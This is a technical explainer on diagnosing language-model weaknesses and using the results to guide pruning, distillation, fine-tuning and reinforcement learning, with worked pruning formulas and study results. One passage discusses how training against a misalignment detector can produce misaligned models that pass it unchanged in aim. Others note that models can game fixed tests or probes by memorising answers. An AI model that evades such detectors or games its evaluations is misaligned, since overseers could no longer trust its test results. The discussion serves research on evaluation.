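# Using diagnostic signals to guide pruning, distillation and fine-tuning of language models

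## What a diagnostic signal is, and how it can change a model

A diagnostic signal is a measurement of where or why a language model fails, or of which parts of the model matter for a task. Examples include a list of the test questions a model got wrong and an estimate of how much worse it would do without one of its internal parts. Developers who want to make a model small enough for a phone, or improve its arithmetic, can use these measurements to decide what to delete, what to teach a smaller model, or what to train on next. It is hard to tell whether the measurements helped, because models often improve for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

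### The parts of a language model

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text before it. It does so with billions of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed while people use the model. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one internal plan. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and adjusting the working parts of models, describe that plan. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads working side by side, and each head picks out earlier tokens that bear on the current one and carries information over from them. The feed-forward block then processes every token position separately; its individual units are neurons. Both blocks add their results to a running store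 of numbers, the residual stream, which passes up through the stack. Leaving out a rescaling step,

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

Activations are the values in a model's heads, neurons and residual stream as it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Because each block only adds to the residual stream, researchers can break a prediction down into contributions from particular heads and neurons. Much of the diagnosis that looks inside a model depends on this breakdown.

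### Four ways to change a model

Pruning removes weights, neurons, heads or layers from a trained model. Many methods use a calibration set, a small text sample that the developer runs through the model to see which parts contribute much to its output. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which replaces individual weights with zeros scattered through the weight matrices, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or layers and so makes the model easier to speed up on standard hardware. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning sets to zero.

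In distillation, a developer runs text through a large model, the teacher, and trains a separate, smaller model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a form in which the student matches the teacher's "softened" outputs. These are the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, flattened so that the less likely answers still influence training, and they carry more information than the right answer alone. In a simpler version, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote.

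Supervised fine-tuning starts with a trained model and a set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce those answers, but doesn't change the model's size.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't change the model's size, but the developer supplies prompts and a scoring rule instead of written answers. The rule gives each of the model's attempts a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. For a maths problem, the rule may just compare the final number with an answer key.

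### Behavioural and internal signals

Behavioural signals come from the model's answers. The crudest is a total score, which is nearly useless for deciding what to do next because a benchmark (a standard set of test items) usually mixes many abilities. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns item-by-item results into a weakness profile, a list of low-scoring abilities described in words. It found that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, but only 49.1% of those requiring trigonometry in geometric figures.

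It is easier to find out which items a model fails than why it fails them. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts mistakes in worked solutions into types such as counting, calculation and unit conversion, and tests whether models can recognise them. GPT-3.5 often mislabelled the other types as calculation errors. Developers now commonly have one model explain another's failures, and they should treat these explanations as measurements with their own error rate.

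Internal signals come from the weights and activations. An importance score estimates how much worse the model would perform without a given part, and pruning methods differ largely in how they calculate it. Localisation is the search for the layers, heads or neurons that carry a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues rank localisation techniques by how far they support a causal claim. Looking for large weights or activations takes little compute, but a large value in one layer may cancel out in a later one. Switching a component off, or overwriting its activation with one from a different input, gives much stronger evidence that the component drives the behaviour. This requires a separate run of the model for every component tested, which soon becomes impractical in a large model, so researchers often use gradients (estimates of how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part) to shortlist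 components first.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, records the activations each input produces at a given layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. This training does not change the language model. If the probe predicts well, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it to produce its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend following a probe with an intervention on the component.

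### Diagnose, change, retest

Most work in this field follows the same loop, in which the developer diagnoses a weakness, changes the model based on the diagnosis, and tests it again.

In an invented example, a small model solves 820 of 1,000 arithmetic word problems. Its developer finds that 100 of the problems require converting metres to centimetres or litres to millilitres. The model solves 40 of those, compared with 780 of the other 900. It may have trouble with conversion, or the conversion problems may just be longer. To test which explanation is right, the developer rewrites some easy problems so that only the unit changes, for example from 2 m to 200 cm.

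*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) found this failure in a real model by applying that kind of rewriting to 1,000 generated problems. Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the quantities appeared in a smaller unit, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. The other four systems lost at most 2.6 points, so the weakness was specific to that model and not a result of hard problems. The study also found that many apparent failures on numbers in scientific notation came from the marking program, which could not read answers in the ordinary "8.23 × 10³" form. Training data aimed at those failures would have targeted a weakness that the models did not have.

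Suppose the developer has checked the marking and the conversion weakness is still there. The diagnosis can now guide any of the four methods. For fine-tuning, the developer writes 2,000 conversion problems with worked answers. For distillation, the small model learns from worked answers supplied by a larger one. For reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for reaching the right number on conversion problems. For pruning, the developer can include conversion problems in the calibration set, so that the importance scores reflect which parts of the model are needed for conversion. Afterwards, the developer tests the new model on fresh problems, including both conversion problems and other kinds.

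*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a real run of the loop in which a fault in the training code looked like damage to a model's reasoning. The researchers, who work at Baidu, trained the model further on general text. Its score on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, then fell from 47.27 to 25.14, while its scores on the other benchmarks rose. When the researchers read the model's responses to 5,545 multiple-choice and similar items, they found that 69.25% opened with the right answer, up from 50.39% before the training. But the model then kept writing irrelevant text, and the scorer rejected the result. The training code had skipped the end-of-text marker when it calculated the model's errors, so the model got no direct training in when to stop. The researchers added the marker back into the calculation, kept the data and all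 other settings the same, and trained again. This time the model scored 66.44 on BBH. The share of responses opening with the right answer hardly moved, at 69.31%, which is strong evidence that the repair taught the model to stop and did little to its reasoning.

Other versions of the loop run for many rounds. The workflow in *MM-DataLoop* (2026), for models that handle images and text, has six stages: observe, diagnose, plan, execute, verify and reflect. The reflect stage records the outcome and any rule drawn from it for later rounds. Each round starts again from the original model and trains a new adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Programming with Data* (2026) also restarts from the same base model each round. It mixes the new repair examples with a sample of the old training data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it already had. Starting over takes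 more computing than continuing to train the last version, but the weight changes from a bad round don't carry over to the next.

### Inspecting, selecting and training on the signal

How far a developer can trust a signal depends on how strongly the process optimizes for it. The lightest use is choosing what to inspect. In the invented example, the developer reads the sixty failed conversion problems and loses only an afternoon if they were sorted poorly.

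Selection relies more heavily on the signal, using it to decide which weights to remove, which layers to train, or which examples to include in the training set. Mistakes in the signal therefore affect the model. Training still does not directly reward the model for improving its score on the signal. In the conversion example, the model learns conversion from the 2,000 problems, and the training calculation does not use the original diagnostic test.

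The pressure is greatest when training optimises the signal directly. If the developer rewards the model for its score on the same hundred conversion problems, the model can earn the reward by memorising the answers. If the target is a probe's reading, training may change the activations that the probe reads without changing the model's behaviour.

Matt MacDermott put numbers on the difference between selecting with a test and training on it, in a post about detecting misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) he supposes that only 10% of the available training ideas give an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Train a hundred models and ten are aligned. Nine of those pass the test, and so do nine of the ninety misaligned ones. A developer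 who discards every failure and keeps a model that passes therefore has an aligned model half the time:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Now suppose the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then make the model pass with a tiny change to its weights, without changing its aims, so the chance of an aligned model stays near 10%. He concedes that this half of the argument is intuition, since nobody can be sure which path training would take.

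The 50% figure follows from the set-up, but the set-up's assumptions are generous. MacDermott himself calculates that if the base rate of aligned models is 1%, and they are only twice as likely as others to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, so trying another helps less than the arithmetic implies. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for what developers want, and argues that some should be used in training and others held back. That seems right, and the unit-conversion case suggests how developers might choose between them. It is hard for a model to solve an endless supply of newly generated conversion problems without learning to convert, so training on them is fairly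 safe. Training on a fixed list of a hundred problems, or on a probe, is riskier because the model can much more easily improve its result without learning to convert.

### When a gain counts as evidence

Suppose the invented model goes from 40% to 70% on conversion problems after training on its 2,000 new examples. The diagnosis may explain the gain, or any 2,000 maths examples might have helped, perhaps by getting the model used to the answer format. To find out, the developer needs a matched control, which is a comparison model given the same amount of data or pruning but without the diagnosis. Here, the developer trains a second copy on 2,000 general word problems with identical settings. If that copy reaches 62%, at most eight points of the gain are due to the diagnosis. Even that difference could be chance if each model is tested on a hundred items, because the standard error of the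 difference is then nearly seven points.

Zeng and colleagues based their training experiment on such a comparison. Each model got the same number of new examples, but the control's examples were written with only a general description of what the benchmark covers as a guide. They repeated the training with five random seeds. The equivalent control for pruning is to remove the same share of weights, either at random or using a calibration set unrelated to the diagnosis.

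In reinforcement learning, a control can show how much of a model's improvement depends on the rewards being correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward rules, describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random-reward run, a researcher would have credited the correct rewards with the whole gain, although their correctness accounted for only 7.7 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

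Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes these unreliable gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's earlier training data. This account fits one finding in the review, that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.60% of MATH-500 when shown the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. A rival explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code. *Checking the Checkers* does not settle the question.

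The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition paper newer than the model. A benchmark can reveal such a failure only if it is held out, meaning that it was not used in the diagnosis or the training. Fresh items from the diagnosed benchmark partly meet this requirement. Zeng and colleagues split theirs into one set for finding weaknesses and another for testing, which guards against memorised items but cannot show whether a gain extends to other kinds of task. *MM-DataLoop* labels its five benchmarks a "development suite". The label is accurate because once the results on a benchmark have guided several rounds of training, a high score on it is no longer independent evidence.

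Held-out tests matter just as much when the aim is to preserve a model's performance. Researchers commonly report a pruned model's retention, which is its score on a task divided by the unpruned model's score. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of ways to shrink models, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 83.66% of its performance on knowledge tests but 40.15% on reasoning tests after pruning with Wanda, a popular method.

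## How pruning decides what to remove

Most pruning methods, including Wanda, score the importance of each weight and remove the weights with the lowest scores. These scores are estimates, because removing billions of weights one at a time to test them is impractical. The simplest score uses only the size of the weight. Others also consider the size of its input, how well other weights can compensate for its removal, or its effect on the model's final prediction.

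### Weight size and input size

Nearly all of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which make up most of the attention and feed-forward blocks. A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs:

output i = w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + …

Here x_j is the layer's j-th input, and w_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i.

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute size, |w_ij|, and needs no calibration set. It worked well on earlier, smaller networks, but it fails on large language models. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) pruned OPT-175B this way, and the model's accuracy held only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%.

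The trouble is that a small weight may multiply a very large input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda to deal with this. They cite an earlier finding that in models above roughly six billion weights, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, and that predictions get much worse if those activations are set to zero. Wanda's score is

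S_ij = |w_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where X_j is the list of values that input j takes over all the tokens in the calibration set. Its norm, ‖X_j‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of those values.

Suppose an output has two inputs, with weights 0.5 and 0.2 and input norms 1 and 5. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is smaller. Wanda scores the weights 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and removes the first. Removing the first is better here because each score equals the size of the change in the output over the calibration text when only that weight is removed.

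Sun and colleagues rank each weight only against the other weights feeding the same output, so at 50% sparsity every output loses half of its connections. This worked better than ranking all the weights in a layer together, even for magnitude pruning, though they did not find the same advantage in image classifiers. They prune from the first layer to the last and recompute the inputs as they go, so the scores in later layers reflect the effects of pruning earlier ones. Their calibration set is 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

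### Adjusting the weights that remain

Wanda leaves the surviving weights as they were. SparseGPT, the slightly older method of Frantar and Alistarh, changes them to make up for the ones it removes. For each layer, it tries to minimise the reconstruction error,

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original table of weights, Ŵ is the pruned and adjusted table, and X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration set. The error is therefore the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs. Finding the best possible Ŵ is impractical for a large layer, so SparseGPT approximates it.

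The calculation uses a matrix H, the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of inputs. Entry H_jk is the sum, over all calibration tokens, of input j times input k. The diagonal entry H_jj is therefore ‖X_j‖², and the entries off the diagonal show how closely two inputs move together. SparseGPT's score is

S_ij = w_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj

where [H⁻¹]_jj is the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. This equals the reconstruction error that remains after removing the weight and adjusting all the others feeding the same output as well as possible. The adjustment is

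change in the weights = −(w_ij / [H⁻¹]_jj) × (column j of H⁻¹).

In practice the method adds a small number, λ, to the diagonal of H, a step called damping, so that the inverse can always be computed.

Sun and colleagues show that Wanda is a special case. If the inputs are uncorrelated, every entry of H off the diagonal is zero. With no damping, inverting H then just means inverting each diagonal entry, so [H⁻¹]_jj = 1/‖X_j‖², and

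S_ij = w_ij² × ‖X_j‖² = (|w_ij| × ‖X_j‖)².

This is Wanda's score squared. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so the two scores rank an output's weights the same way. The adjustment to the other weights is zero, because no other input carries any of the lost information.

Wanda and SparseGPT can remove different weights when inputs are correlated. Take three inputs, each with norm 1, and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two inputs are strongly correlated (H_12 = 0.8), and the third is uncorrelated with both. Wanda removes the third weight, which leaves a reconstruction error of 0.4² = 0.16. SparseGPT's scores are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so it removes one of the first two weights and raises the other from 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.09. Without that adjustment the error would be 0.25, more than from removing the third weight, so SparseGPT's score is a good guide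 only if the remaining weights are adjusted.

To reduce computation, SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight matrix in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights in later columns to compensate for each removal. It chooses which weights to remove from a block of 128 columns, makes the adjustments, and then scores the next block using the adjusted weights. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B in under 4.5 hours on one GPU. At 60% sparsity, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, hardly rose.

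Sun and colleagues compared the three methods at 50% sparsity, without retraining the pruned models. The table gives mean accuracy, in per cent, over seven tasks. The last column is for models pruned in a 2:4 pattern, where two weights in every group of four neighbours are zero. Some NVIDIA chips can use this pattern to run faster.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-7B, 2:4 pattern |
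|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 59.99 | 66.97 | 67.08 | 59.99 |
| Magnitude | 46.94 | 62.74 | 60.93 | 44.73 |
| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 66.30 | 67.28 | 50.60 |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 66.67 | 67.03 | 48.53 |

Taking inputs into account makes a large difference, while adjusting the surviving weights adds little when any weight can be removed. The adjustment helps more under the 2:4 pattern, which sometimes forces the removal of an important weight. But this advantage disappears by the size of LLaMA-30B, where SparseGPT, which makes the adjustment, scores 58.91 and Wanda, which does not, scores 59.21. Wanda can also compute its pruning scores about 300 times faster. All of these figures are averages, which can hide much larger losses on particular abilities.

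### Estimating the effect on the whole model

Both Wanda and SparseGPT measure changes in the output of a single layer, which may matter a great deal to the model's final prediction or hardly at all. A gradient score estimates the effect on the prediction itself. Let L be the loss, the model's error in predicting the calibration text. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as the weight w changes slightly. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, so a straight-line estimate of the change in loss is −w × ∂L/∂w. The usual score drops the sign:

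S = |w × ∂L/∂w|.

One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for every weight.

The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong over the distance from w to zero. For example, a model with a single weight and a loss of L = (w − 0.5)² trains to w = 0.5, where the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too. Yet removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 0.25. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this argument. A well-trained model sits near a point where the gradient vanishes, so the effect of removing a weight depends mainly on the curvature of the loss, and a better estimate is ½ × curvature × w². In the one-weight example the curvature is 2, and the formula gives exactly 0.25. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, already used curvature this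 way. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as much the same procedure applied to each output separately, with the layer's output error in place of the whole model's loss.

Research on attribution patching, a related shortcut, suggests that the later layers cause most of the error. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if one activation were replaced by its value from a different input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature at the altered neuron alone. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the whole-network curvature, in several small steps, cut their error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested activations, but the effect of deleting a weight also passes through the later layers, so gradient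 scores for weights probably have the same problem.

### Adding examples from the task

A developer who cares about one task can include examples of it in the calibration data. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) was an early version of this idea. It scored neurons on examples of a task and removed those with low scores, without further training. Tian and colleagues combine scores from general text with scores from task examples.

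The method runs 128 passages of C4 and 128 task examples through the model separately, so each input to a layer has two norms, one from the general text and one from the task examples. If the general norm exceeds the task norm by more than a threshold α, the method treats the input as general-only and scores its weights on the general text. If the task norm is larger by more than α, it scores them on the task examples. Otherwise, it adds the two scores, which gives extra protection to weights that are useful for both. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights as usual.

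Tian and colleagues tested this on Qwen-3 32B, using MMLU (questions from 57 subjects), MedQA (medical licensing questions) and ARC (school science). The unpruned model averaged 72.46%. At 50% sparsity, ordinary Wanda averaged 67.34% and the task-aware version 68.36%, although the task-aware version scored slightly lower on MMLU (76.58% against 76.93%). At 75% sparsity the advantage was 1.37 points, but perplexity on general text rose from 23.72 to 28.47. At 90% sparsity both versions scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. Under the 2:4 pattern the advantage was only 0.33 points.

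These gains are small, and the experiment doesn't isolate their cause. The task examples came from the training portions of the same three benchmarks, while ordinary Wanda was calibrated only on C4. The extra data could explain the whole improvement, because the experiment didn't include ordinary Wanda calibrated on the same mixture of C4 and task examples. The grouping rule can also almost halve a weight's score when the gap between its input's two norms crosses α, although the weight's usefulness has hardly changed.

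Tian and colleagues also report that most inputs in the lower layers are shared, while those in the upper layers tend to be general-only or task-only. They take this as a sign that upper layers specialise. But a fixed threshold would produce the same pattern if activations were larger in the upper layers, because the differences between norms would be larger too.

### Tracing relevance back from the output

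Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use a different estimate of each weight's effect on the model's prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j

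The indices in this formula are reversed from before. Here a_i is the activation of input i, w_ij is the weight connecting it to neuron j, z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j, and R_j is that neuron's relevance. If weights of 0.5 and 0.2 receive activations of 1 and 5, they contribute 0.5 and 1.0, so a neuron with a relevance of 3 passes back 1 through the first weight and 2 through the second. Each weight's score is the relevance passed back through it, averaged over the calibration examples.

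In a linear layer, the basic rule for propagating relevance gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) explain in *RelP* that the method differs in the rest of the transformer, where it holds some quantities constant during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation, so that relevance isn't lost or created. They used both gradients and relevance to predict the effects of swapping activations in GPT-2 Large. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 for the relevance estimates. The test used a single, well-studied grammatical task, and the gap was especially large for this part of the model.

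Hatefi and colleagues used relevance scores for three purposes, one of which was compression. They calibrated on C4 and removed half the weights of three models. Relevance scores gave slightly lower average accuracy than Wanda on all three. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 63.91% to 57.07% with Wanda, 55.18% with relevance scores and 38.77% with magnitude pruning. Relevance scoring needed more data to do well. On TinyLlama, a model with about one billion weights, it reached a perplexity of 11.35 with 8,192 passages, compared with 11.52 for Wanda with only 128. At about five seconds per passage, that comes to more than eleven hours, while Wanda took about two minutes at one second per passage. Relevance scoring also used about 60 GB of graphics memory for one passage, against 5 GB for Wanda, so its small gain in perplexity doesn't justify the extra time and memory for general compression.

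Relevance scores did better at isolating a circuit, a small part of a network that can perform a particular task on its own. Here, the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Hatefi and colleagues calibrated on sets of 128 such sentences, then removed more and more of the low-scoring parts of OPT-125M until accuracy began to drop. With each method at its best setting, relevance scores let them remove the most weights before that point. Wanda also isolated much smaller circuits than gradients did, but it cannot score a whole attention head. No method worked well on heads, perhaps because the task depends on many of them working together.

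The third use was to remove unwanted behaviour. Hatefi and colleagues collected 93 prompts to which OPT-125M gave highly toxic replies and 53 that made it repeat itself. They scored each part of the model by subtracting its relevance on the bad prompts from its relevance on general text, then removed the parts with the lowest scores. These parts contributed a lot to the bad behaviour and little to general text. In the best case, removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, reduced average toxicity without worsening perplexity. Removing about 7,000 individual weights made the replies less repetitive. The effect varied from prompt to prompt, and removing many more parts damaged the model.

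The published prompt-by-prompt results come from the same prompts that Hatefi and colleagues used to choose which neurons to remove, so they do not show whether the repair extends to new prompts. They picked those prompts because the replies were extremely toxic, and almost any change to the model might have produced milder replies. Removing neurons chosen by relevance scores reduced toxicity more than removing those chosen by gradients or Wanda, so the choice of neurons probably mattered. Testing on new prompts, and comparing against the removal of 100 random neurons, would show much more clearly whether the repair generalizes and how much the choice matters.

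### When the calibration text is a poor guide

All these scores except magnitude depend on the calibration set resembling the text the model will process later. Suppose one input to a layer becomes large only when a problem mentions litres. If the calibration set is web text, that input has a small norm, so Wanda gives its weights low scores and may remove them. If it does, the developer won't notice the damage until someone asks the model about litres.

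Adjusting the surviving weights risks overfitting, in which the new weights match the calibration passages closely but other text less well. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) found that minimising reconstruction error can cause this. In one experiment, increasingly thorough adjustments to a pruned OPT-125M cut the error from 0.019 to 0.004. Mean perplexity on three collections of text improved from 41.47 to 34.97, but mean accuracy on seven tasks went from 38.00% to 37.77%. These figures are weak evidence of overfitting, because the unpruned model scored only 37.75% and there was no lost accuracy to recover. They do show that a developer can remove almost four-fifths of the reconstruction error without improving task accuracy.

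Wanda is less prone to overfitting because it fits no new weights and needs only one norm for each input. Hatefi and colleagues found that the distribution of Wanda's scores hardly changed when they used a single passage instead of 128, while relevance scores varied much more. But stable scores can still be misleading if all the passages are of the wrong kind.

Even calibration sets of the right kind can give very different results. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) pruned attention heads from four small models that solve maths problems step by step. He scored each head by how much the loss rose when he replaced the head's output with its average. The scores carried almost no information when he measured the loss on the final answer. A model usually states its answer in its reasoning before it gives it formally, so predicting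 the final answer is little more than copying, and the loss there was close to zero.

Mishra then compared choosing heads by their effect on the answer with choosing them by their effect on the reasoning. He removed 40 or 44 of the 336 heads in two models with 1.5 billion weights. Scoring heads on the answer instead of the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 27.6 points in one model and 32.2 in the other. The result held for all five calibration sets he drew for each model. The evidence was much less clear at seven billion weights. In one model, three calibration sets gave differences of −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points, although all of them came from the same collection of problems. A developer who tried only one set could have concluded that either scoring method was better, depending on the set.

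### Judging parts one at a time

A method that scores each part separately can miss the effect of removing several together. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, removing either of the first two leaves an error of only 0.09, because the other can compensate. If two weights must go, adding up the separate scores suggests removing both of these. But that leaves an error of 0.9, because neither remains to compensate, while removing one of them and the third weight leaves an error of 0.25. SparseGPT avoids this particular mistake because only later columns can compensate for a removal. After counting the second weight as compensation for the first, it gives the second a score of 0.25.

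Checking every combination in a real model is infeasible. One of Mishra's smaller models has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, which make about 31 billion pairs and far more groups of three. Researchers therefore use faster checks. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that at high sparsity, attribution patching discards heads that matter because they work together. They use it only to make a shortlist, then test the connections within it using a slower method. This approach kept those heads and ran 46% faster than the baseline methods.

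Mishra tested whether the effects of removing single neurons add up to the effect of removing them together. He estimated both for 50 groups of 100 neurons. In every group, the individual effects summed to a fall in loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50. Some of this disagreement may be rounding error, since the typical effect of one neuron was smaller than the smallest change he could reliably measure. Effects this small also make it hard to rank neurons for pruning. When he scored single neurons on two halves of the calibration data, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.06 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

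He also tried to isolate the neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting their importance on other text. Removing the top 1% of neurons on this adjusted score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% on the plain score and less than 0.1 for random neurons. The adjusted score missed neurons that are important for reasoning because they are also important for other tasks. Hatefi and colleagues used a similar subtraction to find neurons behind toxic replies, but their aim was to spare neurons with general uses. Developers should therefore keep the parts of a model that serve several abilities, whether they are trying to preserve one ability or remove an unwanted behaviour.

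## What pruned models lose, and which tests show it

A developer who calibrates pruning on maths problems may preserve a model's maths ability but lose its ability to write code. To check for this, the developer has to compare score drops across tests on which the unpruned model's scores differed. Retention, the pruned model's score divided by the unpruned model's score on the same test, puts these drops on a common scale.

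Retention isn't corrected for guessing. A model that scored 80% on a test with two options per question will still score about 50% if pruning reduces it to guessing, which is a retention of about 62.5% (50/80). On a programming test, a model that can no longer write a working program has a retention of zero. High retention is therefore weaker evidence that an ability survived when it comes from multiple-choice tests than when it comes from programming or maths tests.

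### Early tests of calibration text

In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) ran the first extensive test of whether the choice of calibration text matters, which developers had long treated as a detail. They compressed nine models with SparseGPT, Wanda and two methods that store weights less precisely. For each model, they used ten calibration sets from each of five sources: C4, news articles, Wikipedia and two other large collections of mostly web text.

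The source of the calibration text made little difference to average accuracy. Unpruned LLaMA-7B averaged 64.3%. After SparseGPT removed half its weights in the 2:4 pattern, the average ranged from 52.0% with Wikipedia to 54.0% with RefinedWeb, a filtered web collection. With Wanda, it ranged from 52.2% to 52.7%. The widest gap between sources under SparseGPT was 3.6 points, for Vicuna-7B.

Williams and Aletras nevertheless called the variation substantial, partly because scores on individual tests varied much more than the averages. Across ten calibration samples from C4, LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT scored between 66.4% and 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Later researchers paid more attention to the averages and described the effect as modest. But the study's tests mainly covered commonsense reasoning and included no programming or maths, so it could not have detected whether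 the choice of calibration text severely damaged either skill.

### One calibration text, four abilities

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, tested for exactly that. They used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, always with 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. Their tests fall into four groups:

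- general ability: predicting the last word of a passage, and trivia questions
- commonsense: PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and the easier ARC science questions
- code: writing short Python programs
- maths: GSM8K and a harder set called Minerva

They averaged retention within each group, then averaged the four groups to get a total. The table gives retention in per cent.

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Total |
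|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Code-heavy mixture | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 55.9 |
| Even mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

When calibrated on C4, the default in most pruning research, the model lost almost all of its programming ability. MetaMath had the highest total of the 15 single sources that Xu and colleagues tried, but the model's general retention was 14.5 points lower than with C4. The even mixture takes a quarter of its passages from each of four pools of text, one for each ability. With this mixture, the model kept almost as much general ability as with C4 and more than half of its coding ability. It kept much less maths ability than with MetaMath, so maths text is still the better choice for a developer who cares only about maths.

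A further experiment makes it fairly clear that the content of the text was responsible. Xu and colleagues removed one pool at a time from the mixture and replaced it with more text from the other three, keeping the total amount constant. Removing the code pool reduced code retention from 52.3% to 19.9%, removing the maths pool reduced maths retention from 37.8% to 18.6%, and removing the general pool reduced general retention by 12.8 points. The other abilities did not improve to compensate.

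The main tests include GSM8K and MBPP (a set of Python exercises), and the calibration pools include the training portions of both, so the even mixture may have helped only because it resembled the tests. Xu and colleagues therefore retested the pruned models on benchmarks that shared no task with the calibration text or the main tests. The even mixture had a total retention of 64.4% on these benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for MetaMath and 44.4% for C4. Its lead over C4 was 20.0 points, slightly more than the 18.8 points on the main tests, so resemblance to particular tests explains little of the benefit.

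But these held-out benchmarks cover the same four abilities as the mixture, so they do not show how the model would do on an ability the mixture leaves out, such as translation. The loss of coding ability under C4 suggests it could do very badly. The study used only English text and did not test safety.

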